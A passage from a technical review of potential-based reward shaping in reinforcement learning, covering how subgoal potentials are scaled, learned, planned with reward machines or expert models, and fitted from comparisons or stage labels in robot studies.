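These figures depend on the reward at the exit, the discount factor and the number of steps still to go. If the exit paid 10,000 instead of 1, the two rises would be 519 and 646. If γ were 0.9, V∗ would be 0.150, 0.282 and 0.590, and the second rise would grow from 0.065 to 0.308. A person can recognise a useful doorway without knowing any of these quantities, so a designer has to find the heights another way, such as trying several, letting the agent learn them, or computing them in a simplified model of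 the task.

### Trying several heights

Okudo and Yamada set the height of their counting potential by grid search, training agents with several heights and keeping the best. In both navigation tasks, the best height was a hundredth of the goal reward (0.01 in four-rooms and 100 in pinball), and a wrong height slowed learning.

The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out. By Wiewiora's equivalence, giving a table-based learner a potential with a height of 1 has the same effect as starting it with a guess of 2 for every state beyond the second doorway, although no state in the building is worth more than 1. When the agent first reaches the exit, it receives the task reward of 1 and loses a potential of 2, so its first success counts as −1. The move that led outside now looks worse than the moves the agent has never tried, whose table entries are still zero. The agent will favour those moves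 until their entries have fallen too. With a height of 0.01, the first success counts as 0.98.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits on the potential from this kind of first update. Suppose every entry in the table starts at Q₀. The first time the agent takes an action, the entry for that action rises only if

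R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

where R is the task reward for the step. Reaching the goal should raise the entry. Ending the episode anywhere else, for example by running out of time, should lower it. Because the terminal potential is zero, the potential of the state before the end must satisfy

R_step − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < R_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

where R_step is the task reward for an ordinary step and R_goal is the reward for reaching the goal. In the building, with a table of zeros, the potential has to lie between 0 and 1. A counting potential with two subgoals stands at 2η just before the exit, so η must be below 0.5. With n subgoals, the limit is the goal reward divided by n. A hundredth of the goal reward is safe by this test for any series of fewer than 100 subgoals.

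The height is harder to set when every step carries a penalty. In the pick-and-place task, the robot receives −1 for each step and 0 when it succeeds. If the value table starts at zero and γ is 0.99, reaching the first subgoal gives −1 + 0.99η, which is positive only if η is above 1.01. But the goal reward is 0, so the potential just before success has to be negative, and no height meets both conditions. Müller and Kudenko conclude that, in general, changing the scale of a potential cannot correct a mismatch between the task reward and the table's initial values.

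They show that this mismatch can spoil even the ideal potential. They used V∗ as the potential in a grid of 25 by 25 cells with a reward only at the goal. An agent whose entries started at 0 learned quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle. Agents that started at −1 or 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. The best action earns exactly zero under this potential, so if the entries start at 1, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out. If they start at −1, almost any action looks good after one trial, and the agent may keep repeating a poor one. The best starting value lies just below zero. (Müller and Kudenko print it as 0.01, but their argument calls for a negative number, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

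### Shifting the whole potential

Their remedy is to add the same constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. Adding b/(γ − 1) changes the shaping reward by b on every step that does not end the episode. For the robot, b should be 1, which makes the constant −100. An ordinary step then earns an extra 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or 1, and this cancels the cost of the step. The differences between states stay the same, so a person's judgement about which states are further along is unaffected. In general, the right value is

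b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − R_step

Müller and Kudenko tested the rule on a smaller problem with a potential based on the distance to the goal. They tried starting entries of −1, 0 and 1, each with several shifts. When the only reward was at the goal, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting entries. When every step gave a reward of −1, only the matching shift worked well, and even then agents learned very quickly in some runs and not at all in others.

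The failures occur because the terminal potential stays at zero. An agent at a potential of about −20, as in this grid, earns about 20 when the episode ends, wherever it ends. Müller and Kudenko ended each training episode after 250 steps, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. In theory, enough random exploration would correct this, but the runs ended before it did. For a person's subgoals, a shift therefore suits long episodes that rarely time out.

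The rule was also useful for a neural network, whose starting values are not all the same. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of -1. With the car's speed as the potential, agents solved the task reliably only with a shift of 0 or 1, and 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below helped, while shifts above zero ruined learning. Beyond that, the exact value made little difference.

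### Why equal heights pay less and less

A counting potential has a further weakness that neither a search over η nor a different goal reward can remove. Going from k achieved subgoals to k + 1 earns

η × (γ − k(1 − γ))

which shrinks as k grows. At a discount factor of 0.99, the decline hardly matters. At 0.9, the tenth subgoal earns nothing and the eleventh earns a penalty. The discount applies to the whole potential, so the higher the agent already stands, the larger the rise it needs to come out ahead.

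Müller and Kudenko point out that a continuous potential always has this problem for small enough improvements. At a potential of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, any improvement smaller than about 0.009 earns a negative shaping reward. They recommend a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest improvement to earn a positive shaping reward is the same everywhere. V∗ has this shape in the building, where every step closer to the exit multiplies it by 1/0.99. Later subgoals should therefore have larger heights than earlier ones, which is impossible with one shared η.

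### How much tuning matters

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping rewards for a walking humanoid robot. It found that the potential-based rewards were significantly more robust to scaling and therefore easier to tune.

This is compatible with the grid search. A potential of the wrong size does less harm than a bonus of the wrong size because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it can still slow learning.

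It is less clear whether the search is worth the extra training. In four-rooms, human subgoals with a counting potential saved an average of 18 episodes in reaching 50 steps, and each run still took about 36 episodes. Training an agent with even one extra height would therefore use more episodes than the shaping saved. A search makes sense if the designer can reuse the height for many agents or tasks, or can search in a simulation that is quick to run, but it defeats the purpose of shaping when a single robot is learning a single task.

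### Learning the heights during training

An agent can estimate the value of each subgoal from its own experience instead of using an η fixed in advance. Grzes and Kudenko's SARSA-RS, for example, groups states into a few abstract states, learns a value for each, and uses those values as the potential. The agent can learn these values sooner than the values of individual states because there are far fewer groups.

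The designer still has to assign every state to a group. That is easy for a grid with four rooms, but almost impossible for a robot arm whose state consists of 25 continuous measurements. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, replace the grouping of states with a division of each episode. With n subgoals in a fixed order, an episode has n + 1 parts, and each part is one abstract state. The method works as follows:

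1. The agent starts in abstract state z₀ and moves to the next one each time it achieves the next subgoal.
2. The potential at any moment is V(z), the current value of the abstract state the agent is in. The shaping reward is γV(z') − V(z).
3. While the agent remains in z, the method counts the steps, k, and adds up the discounted task reward, r_h.
4. When the agent achieves the next subgoal and enters z', the method updates the value of the part it has just finished:

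V(z) ← V(z) + α(r_h + γᵏV(z') − V(z))

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that each update removes. Okudo and Yamada's printed procedure makes this update only at subgoals. Every value would stay at zero in a task that gives reward only at the goal. They correct this in *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021), where the procedure also updates at the goal and resets the accumulated reward after each part.

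Suppose the agent in the building follows the 20-step route in every episode, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first two parts take 7 steps each and the last takes 6. The values develop like this:

| After episode | Before the first doorway, V(z₀) | Between the doorways, V(z₁) | After the second doorway, V(z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.443 | 0.832 |
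| Many | 0.826 | 0.886 | 0.951 |

The final values for the two doorways equal V∗ exactly, without anyone having to supply a height. The value for the first part is slightly below V∗ at the start because it reflects the 20-step route. If the agent later switches to the 19-step route, it goes from the first part straight to the exit, and V(z₀) rises to 0.835.

Real agents wander at first, so early estimates are much lower. If the last part takes 100 steps instead of 6, its value is 0.370. The potential therefore changes as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko proved that policy invariance can hold despite such changes.

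The table also shows why the method gives no help at the start. Until the agent first reaches the exit, all the values are zero, so all the shaping rewards are zero too, including those for reaching doorways. The method helps afterwards, because information about the exit reaches the first part of the route by the third episode, whereas an agent that updates one state at a time, from the state that follows it, would need about 20 episodes. By contrast, a counting potential with a fixed height rewards the first doorway the agent reaches, when the agent needs guidance most.

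Okudo and Yamada suggest that starting values other than zero might help early in training, but they leave open how to choose them. A designer choosing them by hand would again need to know roughly what each subgoal is worth, though a mistake would matter less than with a fixed height because the agent would correct the value as it learned.

### What learned heights achieved

Okudo and Yamada tested the method on the same three kinds of task as before, again with subgoals from human participants. Moves in this version of four-rooms always succeeded. The table gives the average number of episodes to reach the strictest threshold in each navigation task:

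| Method | Four-rooms, 50 steps | Pinball, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned potential, human subgoals | 33.0 | 115 |
| Learned potential, random subgoals | 36.3 | 147 |
| No shaping | 51.8 | 163 |
| Spike potential, human subgoals | 59.6 | 157 |

In four-rooms, agents with a learned potential were significantly faster than agents without shaping at all four thresholds, whether their subgoals were human or random. Agents with human subgoals were significantly faster than those with random ones at two of the four thresholds. This advantage was small, at 3.3 episodes in the table, and the runs were again not fully independent.

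The pinball result is more informative. At the 2,000-, 1,000- and 500-step thresholds, learning was significantly faster with human subgoals than with random subgoals, the spike potential or no shaping. Random subgoals were not significantly better than no shaping at any threshold. The counting potential had produced the opposite pattern in this task.

The average number of episodes needed to reach 1,000 steps in pinball shows the same change. Agents without shaping took 101 episodes in both studies, so a rough comparison is reasonable. With human subgoals, agents took 56.7 episodes using a learned potential and 63.7 using a counting potential. With random subgoals, they took 89.1 and 72.4, respectively. Learning the heights thus seems to have made good subgoals slightly more useful and poor ones less useful.

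This fits the suspicion that the counting potential helped partly because of its small penalties. A learned potential imposes no penalties until the agent has found the goal. The evidence is indirect, but it makes the pinball result one of the better signs that people choose useful subgoals.

The spike potential was probably at a disadvantage in these comparisons. In four-rooms, Okudo and Yamada tried heights of 1, 10 and 100 and chose 1, the same as the goal reward. They didn't try anything smaller, although a hundredth of the goal reward had worked best for the counting potential. In pinball, they set the spike's height to the goal reward of 10,000. A lower spike would still have been misleading, but it might have done less harm.

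In the robot task, agents with human subgoals reached 60 percent success about 30 epochs sooner than agents without shaping. Agents with random subgoals or a spike potential never reached that level. Final success rates were 67 percent with human subgoals, 63 percent without shaping, 49 percent with the spike and 43 percent with random subgoals. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so the four-point lead over no shaping is weak evidence that human subgoals improve final performance.

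Okudo and Yamada also compared their method with SARSA-RS, which used three hand-made groups of states. SARSA-RS did better in both navigation tasks, so a person who can describe the whole state space can evidently give the agent useful information that two marked states do not. In the robot task, where the groups came from simply dividing up the continuous measurements, SARSA-RS did worse than two well-chosen subgoals.

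In *Learning Potential in Subgoal-based Reward Shaping* (2023), Okudo and Yamada present the learned potential as a replacement for η. They argue that the right height depends on the task's reward function, which the person choosing it may not know. They report that an agent using the learned potential learned faster than an unshaped agent and agents using several other shaping methods, and that participants' subgoals again worked better than random ones. The learned potential also did better than a fixed one when the task mixed positive and negative rewards. This makes sense, because a counting potential can only rise, even if the next part of the task brings negative rewards.

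The experiments showed no gain in tasks that penalize every step. Two things may explain this, though the experiments didn't isolate either. The values in such tasks are negative, so remaining in the same part of the episode earns a small positive shaping reward. Ordinary learners also need less help, because the penalties already make them explore systematically if their value estimates start at zero. The finding also casts some doubt on the earlier robot result, since that task had a penalty of 1 for every step.

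### Planning with a reward machine

A designer can calculate the heights before training so that they are useful from the first episode. This requires a small model of the task, and for subgoals the natural choice is a reward machine. A reward machine is an automaton, a set of numbered states with rules for moving between them. Events such as "picked up the key" trigger the moves, and each move can carry a reward. The current state records which subgoals the agent has achieved.

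*Reward Machines* (2020) describes how to turn such a machine into a potential. The designer treats it as a tiny Markov decision process, in which the states are the machine's states and the actions are the events. Value iteration then calculates what each state is worth by repeating

v(u) ← max [r(u, e) + γv(u')]

until the values stop changing. Here u is a machine state, e is an event, r(u, e) is the reward for that event and u' is the state that follows. The maximum is over all the events possible in u.

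This method handles partial orders without special rules. Suppose the robot needs a key and a torch, collected in either order, before it can open a door for a reward of 1. The machine has four states: neither item, key only, torch only, and both. Let γ be 0.9, and let all values start at zero.

- **First pass.** With both items, opening the door earns 1, so that state has a value of 1. The others are still at zero.
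- **Second pass.** With only the key or only the torch, the robot is one event away from having both. Each of these states has a value of 0.9 × 1, or 0.9.
- **Third pass.** With neither item, the robot can pick up either one. This state has a value of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and further passes change nothing.

If these values serve as the potential, picking up the first item earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is zero, whichever item it is. Picking up the second also earns zero, and so does opening the door, once the task reward is included. A step on which nothing happens costs 0.081 with no items, 0.09 with one and 0.1 with both. The agent loses reward by delaying, whereas a counting potential pays it for making progress. (*Reward Machines* prints the potential as −v(u). With the shaping reward as defined here, that sign would pay the agent for delaying, so the example uses v(u).)

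A count of achieved subgoals would also treat the key and the torch alike. The machine is more useful than a count when there are several ways to finish. Suppose a master card can replace both items. A robot with neither item is then one event away from being able to open the door, so the value of that state rises from 0.81 to 0.9. Picking up the key no longer brings the robot closer, so it earns a shaping reward of −0.09, the same as doing nothing, whereas a counting potential would still reward it.

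There are two costs. The machine can become large, because ten subgoals in no fixed order require 1,024 states, compared with 11 if the order is fixed. The method also ignores everything about the environment except the events, so a leg of one step and a leg of a hundred count the same. In the building, this makes the levels too high and the rises too small:

| Source of the potential | Start | First doorway | Second doorway |
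|---|---|---|---|
| V∗ | 0.835 | 0.886 | 0.951 |
| Learned values, 20-step route | 0.826 | 0.886 | 0.951 |
| Reward machine | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Counting potential, height 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A rough guess about distance would improve the machine's values. If a person guesses that each leg takes ten steps, the values become 0.747, 0.826 and 0.914. The rises between them are then 0.079 and 0.087, closer to the ideal 0.052 and 0.065 than the machine's 0.01. People may find it easier to guess a number of steps than a height in units of reward, though none of these studies asked them to.

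*Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) uses the same calculation for ordinary machines, then adds features that record whether the distance to the next subgoal has fallen, so the agent can receive guidance between subgoals as well as at them. These methods assume that the agent can detect when an event has happened. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adapt the potential for cases where the machine state is uncertain.

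### Planning with an expert's model

A person who can describe more than a list of events can supply a richer model. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses an expert's simplified version of the task and a rule, also from the expert, that assigns each real state to a simplified state. A planner solves the simplified task, and the value it finds for each simplified state becomes the potential of all the real states assigned to it.

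They tested this on a simulated agent that moves continuously around a flat arena and can drag objects with a magnet. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task, which takes hundreds of moves. The tasks included going around a wall, fetching a key to unlock a door, crossing an area with lava, and delivering one of several objects. In most of them, the layout changed between episodes.

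Jewett and Saisubramanian compared two models that a person might plausibly give. The "grid" model divides the arena into cells, while the "room" model records only which room the agent is in and what it is near. In both, a planner finds the shortest path to the goal, and the potential is minus the cost of that path. This sets the heights automatically, but in units of path cost rather than task reward. If each move between cells has a cost of 1, a state ten cells from the goal has a potential of −10, although the reward for reaching the goal is only 1. That potential is far outside the limits Müller and Kudenko derived for a value table that starts at zero. The agent still learned, but it used a different kind of algorithm, which adjusts a neural network policy directly.

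Their full method also tells the agent which simplified state to aim for next. With the grid model, it had the highest success rates on the four tasks for which they plot learning over time. Shaping alone, with the same potential but no instructions about the next state, matched the full method at going around the wall and came close in the key task. It did worse when objects or lava were in new places each time. The right heights can evidently be enough when the route is fixed, but not when the agent also has to find the route in each new layout.

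The level of detail mattered as much as the method. The room model was sufficient for the key task, where picking up the key and passing through the door are clear stages. It failed in the wall and lava tasks because each arena had only one room, so nearly all the states had the same potential and the agent received almost no guidance. A person who thinks in rooms would have described those arenas correctly, but too coarsely to help the agent.

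A model can also merge states that need to be separate. In the key task, a simple grid puts both sides of a locked door in the same cell. The planner then can't distinguish which side the agent is on, and may direct it somewhere it cannot reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell. They found smaller errors tolerable, such as the agent passing through a door before it is marked as open in the model.

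## Potentials from comparisons and progress ratings

Few people can write down a simplified model of a task, but many more can pick which of two pictures shows the task further along, or mark the boundaries between stages in a recording. Their judgements cover only the states they saw, while the agent needs a potential for every state it may visit. Designers therefore train a neural network to reproduce these judgements, then use it to assign a number to any new state, often directly from a camera image. States that look alike tend to get similar numbers.

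### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each state s a score r(s) and assumes that the probability of a judge choosing state B over state A depends only on their scores:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as B's score rises above A's.

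Training adjusts the scores to lower a loss, which is the sum of −ln P over all the answers, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the judge chose. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and one with 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most.

Suppose ten people compare A and B, and seven choose B. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for B equals the observed share, 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If nine people choose B, the best gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If all ten do, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

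Designers usually collect one answer for each of many pairs, rather than asking many people about the same pair. The network averages over similar pairs, including those with contradictory answers.

### Why the gap is not a distance

The gap measures how strongly the judges agree, which depends on how easy it is to tell which state is closer to the goal. A gap of 2.2 is 2.6 times as large as a gap of 0.85, but it doesn't necessarily represent 2.6 times as much progress.

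In the building, ten people who compare the two doorways will probably all choose the second. They will also all choose a spot one step from the exit over the starting point. Both pairs get the same unanimous tally, although V∗ differs by 0.065 in the first pair and 0.165 in the second. If two spots are in different corridors and nobody can see which corridor is shorter, the judges may split evenly even though one spot is five steps closer to the exit. The fitted gap will then be zero.

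The gap would measure distance only if every extra step between two states raised the log-odds of agreement by the same amount everywhere in the building. Even then, the scores would rise evenly with each step, while V∗ rises faster near the exit.

If the designer keeps only the ranking, the potential is even less certain. Take three states in order of progress and a discount factor of 0.99. Potentials of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give shaping rewards of 0.098 and 0.097 for the two moves forward. Potentials of 0.1, 0.11 and 0.9 have the same ranking but give 0.009 and 0.781. With 0.8, 0.805 and 0.9, the first move forward gives a shaping reward of -0.003. All three potentials fit the ranking equally well and preserve the optimal policy, but an agent would learn differently from each.

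### A vision-language model as the judge

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applies this method with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, in place of a person. The model sees two images of a robot's workspace and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." It describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then chooses one or calls them equal. A second network learns scores from these answers, and the potential is

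Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s)))

with a value of zero in terminal states. The formula squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, as Müller and Kudenko's limits require.

The comparisons still don't determine the size of the shaping reward. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, but it moves the states to a different part of the curve. If A scores 0 and B scores 0.85, their potentials are 0.45 and 0.63, and moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.174. If A scores 3 and B scores 3.85, the same move earns only 0.015.

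The system collects 20 comparisons after every 4,000 steps of training and refits the potential to all the comparisons so far. It then recalculates the shaping rewards for its stored experience. Because the potential changes during training, the method relies on Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the theorem.

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated tasks in which a robot arm operates an object. They checked its answers for every ordered pair of 100 images from each task against the true distances. Always choosing the image in the same position in the pair would be right 49.5 percent of the time.

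| Task | Correct answers | Learning compared with no shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

These accuracies are low because the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. The model that judged the last four tasks also chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, whatever the images showed. The agents still learned the button-pressing task faster than agents trained with a hand-written dense reward that used exact positions.

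An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the fitted score directly as a reward instead of as a potential. For a fair comparison, Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to it. RL-VLM-F then helped about as much as their potential-based method with the window and the microwave, but hindered learning with the button, the burner and the light switch. Both methods learn from the same kind of answers, so this is evidence for using the score as a potential, especially when the judge is often wrong.

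A separate experiment on the door task tested the effect of accuracy more directly. A program that knew the true distances gave the answers, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of them at random, with 20 runs at each accuracy level. Learning became more efficient once at least 60 percent of the answers were correct, and higher accuracy helped further. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start more slowly than agents without shaping, but even agents that received only wrong answers did better than unshaped agents over the whole of training.

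Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may encourage exploration even when it points the wrong way. Random subgoals had a similar effect in Okudo and Yamada's pinball task. Comparing a shaped agent with an unshaped one can therefore overstate the value of the judgements, and a potential fitted to random answers would be a better baseline.

These experiments used no human answers, so they don't show how much human comparisons would add. A person could probably tell an open drawer from a closed one more reliably than these models did, but a run of a million steps uses about 5,000 comparisons, which would take almost seven hours at five seconds each. Ten comparisons per batch worked about as well as 20, so half that time might be enough.

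The wording of the question may also affect the answers. If one image shows the door further open but the robot no longer holding it, it is unclear which image is closer to the goal. For the microwave, burner and light switch, the researchers instructed the model to judge the object first and consider the gripper only if the object was in the same state in both images. They used the same rule to decide which answers were correct. This may partly explain the higher accuracy on these tasks, although a different model judged them.

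### Turning stage labels into progress

Unlike comparisons, progress ratings have a natural zero and maximum, because people can agree that a task is at 0 when it starts and at 1 when it is complete. Assigning numbers to the states in between is harder.

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that fold T-shirts. People take very different amounts of time to flatten a shirt, so labelling each video frame with the fraction of the recording that has elapsed could give the same flat shirt 0.2 in one recording and 0.8 in another.

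They instead divided the task into named stages. Annotators watched recordings of people controlling the robot and marked the first and last frame of each stage, using five stages for 500 recordings and eight finer stages for another 200. The researchers discarded recordings with missing stages or serious mistakes.

The annotators never had to say how far along the shirt was. The numbers came from the average share of time that each stage took. With five stages, these shares were 5 percent for grabbing the shirt, 5 for moving it to the centre, 25 for flattening, 55 for folding and 10 for putting it away. A frame's label is

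y = (shares of all earlier stages) + (share of this stage) × (fraction of this stage completed)

Halfway through folding, the label is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.625, however long the recording is.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use a simpler rule. People mark keyframes, which are the moments that separate one sub-task from the next. The system then takes the same number of sample points from each segment and numbers them evenly from 0 to 1, so every segment covers an equal part of the scale. The two rules would label the building as follows:

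| Rule | Start | First doorway | Second doorway | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of time (SARM) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Equal segments (Robo-Dopamine) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The building's segments are almost equally long, so the two sets of labels are similar. But for the T-shirt, equal segments would put the start of folding at 0.6 instead of 0.35. Either set of labels works like a counting potential that also rises between subgoals, so it guides the agent towards the next one. In both systems, people decide where the stages begin and end, and a formula determines how much progress each stage counts for.

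### What the stage labels added in SARM

SARM's network estimates the stage first and then the progress within it. It uses the first frame of the episode, eight recent frames spaced a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. Progress mostly rises in successful demonstrations, so a network trained only on them could learn to predict rising progress every time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added training clips that run partly backwards.

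SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 attempts by a robot, which were divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 30 correctly when trained without the backward clips. ReWiND, an earlier network that learns from elapsed time, classified 27 correctly. SARM also had about half of ReWiND's error in estimating progress on human demonstrations, but that test measured error against SARM's own labels. The robot attempts are better evidence that the stages helped, though the two networks also differ in design.

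In its main experiment, SARM uses progress to weight imitation rather than as a shaping reward. It subtracts the progress at the start of each short piece of a demonstration from the progress at the end, without discounting, and uses the difference to set how strongly the robot's policy imitates that piece. Pieces with rapid progress get full weight, and pieces where progress falls get none. The invariance theorem does not apply because the robot is not learning to maximise a reward.

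The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 12 attempts with each policy:

| Training data | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equally weighted | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Weighting by progress clearly helped with the crumpled shirt. The advantage of human stage labels over elapsed time is less certain. Fisher's exact test, which suits samples as small as these, gives p-values of 0.19 and 0.10 for the differences between SARM and ReWiND.

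Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a cube. They report better performance, but SARM's rewards replaced the hand-written ones instead of being added to a task reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to that experiment either.

Marking stages for every task takes a lot of work. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace the task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as pulling and pouring, plus a class for everything else. They trained a network on 66 hours of recordings to recognise these actions, then used its output to help a second network estimate progress.

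The second network's training labels are −(T − t)/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the recording. This is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, minus 1. SARM was designed to avoid using elapsed time as the label, but the researchers found this label easier to adapt to robot attempts of different lengths. The action labels help the network recognise where it is in the task, but no longer set the progress values.

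Comparing two simplified versions of SARM2 gives a cleaner test of what such labels add, because the versions differed mainly in whether they used the estimated action. Across ten tasks, the average squared error was 0.034 without it and 0.026 with it. The full system's error was 0.020.

On five common tasks, general-purpose reward models based on vision-language models had errors four to six times as large as SARM2's, mainly because they overestimated progress. One of them improved after fine-tuning on the ten tasks, but it still did worse than much smaller networks trained only on those tasks.

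In SARM2, people also annotated about 100 attempts by an early version of the robot's policy, so that the network could learn what the robot's own mistakes looked like. The robot then practised without further labels, and its success rate rose from 58 to 100 percent at folding shorts and from 50 to 90 percent at cleaning a whiteboard.

### Why the discount factor must stay in the formula

When a network's estimate of progress serves as the potential Φ, the shaping reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The simpler formula Φ(s') − Φ(s), which rewards the agent for each gain in progress and penalizes it for each loss, leaves out γ, and the agent can exploit this omission.

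Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent steps from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 1, then back again. It earns 1 on the first step and loses 1 on the second, but discounting reduces the loss to 0.99, so the agent gains 0.01 per loop. An agent that repeats the loop forever collects about 0.50 in total. With γ in the formula, the two rewards cancel, as they did for the single doorway.

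Tan and colleagues derive the general result. Over an endless episode, the undiscounted differences add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is the same for every policy. The second rewards the agent at every step for being in a high-potential state. An agent may therefore prefer to stay in a promising state rather than take a risk to finish the task, which Tan and colleagues call a semantic trap.

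For example, suppose a robot is holding a part above the slot where it belongs, with a potential of 0.9. If it tries to insert the part, it has an even chance of success, which earns the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the part breaks, and the potential stays at 0. With a terminal potential of 0, the two choices have these values:

| Reward | Try to insert the part | Wait forever |
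|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Task reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Task reward plus Φ(s') − Φ(s) | −0.4 | 0 |

With the correct formula, trying is still better by 0.5. Without γ, waiting is better, so the agent has an incentive never to finish.

As Müller and Kudenko pointed out, the correct formula still penalizes small improvements at a high potential. Waiting earns an even larger penalty, so the agent has a reason to continue. But a designer who saw only the penalties might remove γ, which would turn them into rewards but reopen the loop.

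### Robo-Dopamine's rewards and results

Robo-Dopamine keeps the discount factor. Its vision-language model learned from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people, covering more than 350 tasks. It compares images from before and after a change and estimates progress as a fraction of what remained, or loss as a fraction of what the agent had achieved. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 is therefore a gain of one half. Using these fractions keeps the running total between 0 and 1, however many estimates the system adds up. The system averages this total with two direct estimates, one relative to the start and one relative to the goal, to limit accumulated error.

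The reward is

r_gold + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where r_gold is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The added part has the potential form, so it preserves the optimal policies for r_gold. But on real robots, the same network also decides when the task is complete, by checking whether its progress estimate has reached 0.95. If it gives that score to a part that is almost in its slot, the optimal policy for r_gold may be to leave the part there. The theorem does not protect against this, because the mistake is in the task reward itself.

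The risk is not negligible, since the network made 13 mistakes in a separate test, with a somewhat different rule, when sorting 180 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that an episode never ends. If an attempt runs out of time at a potential of 0.9, the agent keeps the discounted 0.9 unless the designer sets the terminal potential to zero.

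Tan and colleagues compared their shaping with a sparse reward on ten simulated and eight real tasks:

| Measure | Sparse reward | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Attempts needed in simulation | 560 | 395 |
| Success on real robots | 68.0% | 95.2% |
| Attempts needed on real robots | 183 | 150 |

"Attempts needed" is the number of attempts taken to reach 80 percent of the final success rate. In simulation, the shaping mainly saved time, as the theory would suggest. On real robots, it also raised the final success rate by 27 percentage points. These robots had human help beyond the labels, since their policies started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and a person corrected unsafe actions during training.

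Removing the policy-invariant form reduced average success on three real tasks from 85.0 to 41.3 percent. The robots reached states that were good enough and stayed there, as the derivation predicts. However, the paper doesn't specify exactly what reward replaced that form, so the missing γ may not account for the whole drop.

The same experiment measures the value of human input more directly. The network has already trained on thousands of hours of other tasks, but Tan and colleagues still adapt it with a single well-chosen human demonstration before training on a new task. Without this step, success fell from 85.0 to 63.2 percent, because the network sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

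The value of the human keyframes is harder to isolate, because Tan and colleagues did not train a version on elapsed time alone. On seven sets of recordings, the network put frames in the right order far more reliably than two earlier systems. But it had also learned from much more data, and a test of order doesn't measure whether the step sizes are right. When classifying finished attempts, the network scored 92.8 percent with several camera views and 83.9 percent with one, the same as the general-purpose model GPT-5.

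## Whether policy invariance makes wrong subgoals harmless

The invariance theorem seems to make a person's wrong subgoals harmless to the final policy. The subgoals affect the agent only through the potential, and shaping with any potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the person picks the wrong doorways as subgoals, the agent may learn more slowly, but it should still find the best route. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this reasoning to justify small, error-prone models as judges, since wrong labels should shrink the gain in learning speed without making the final policy worse.

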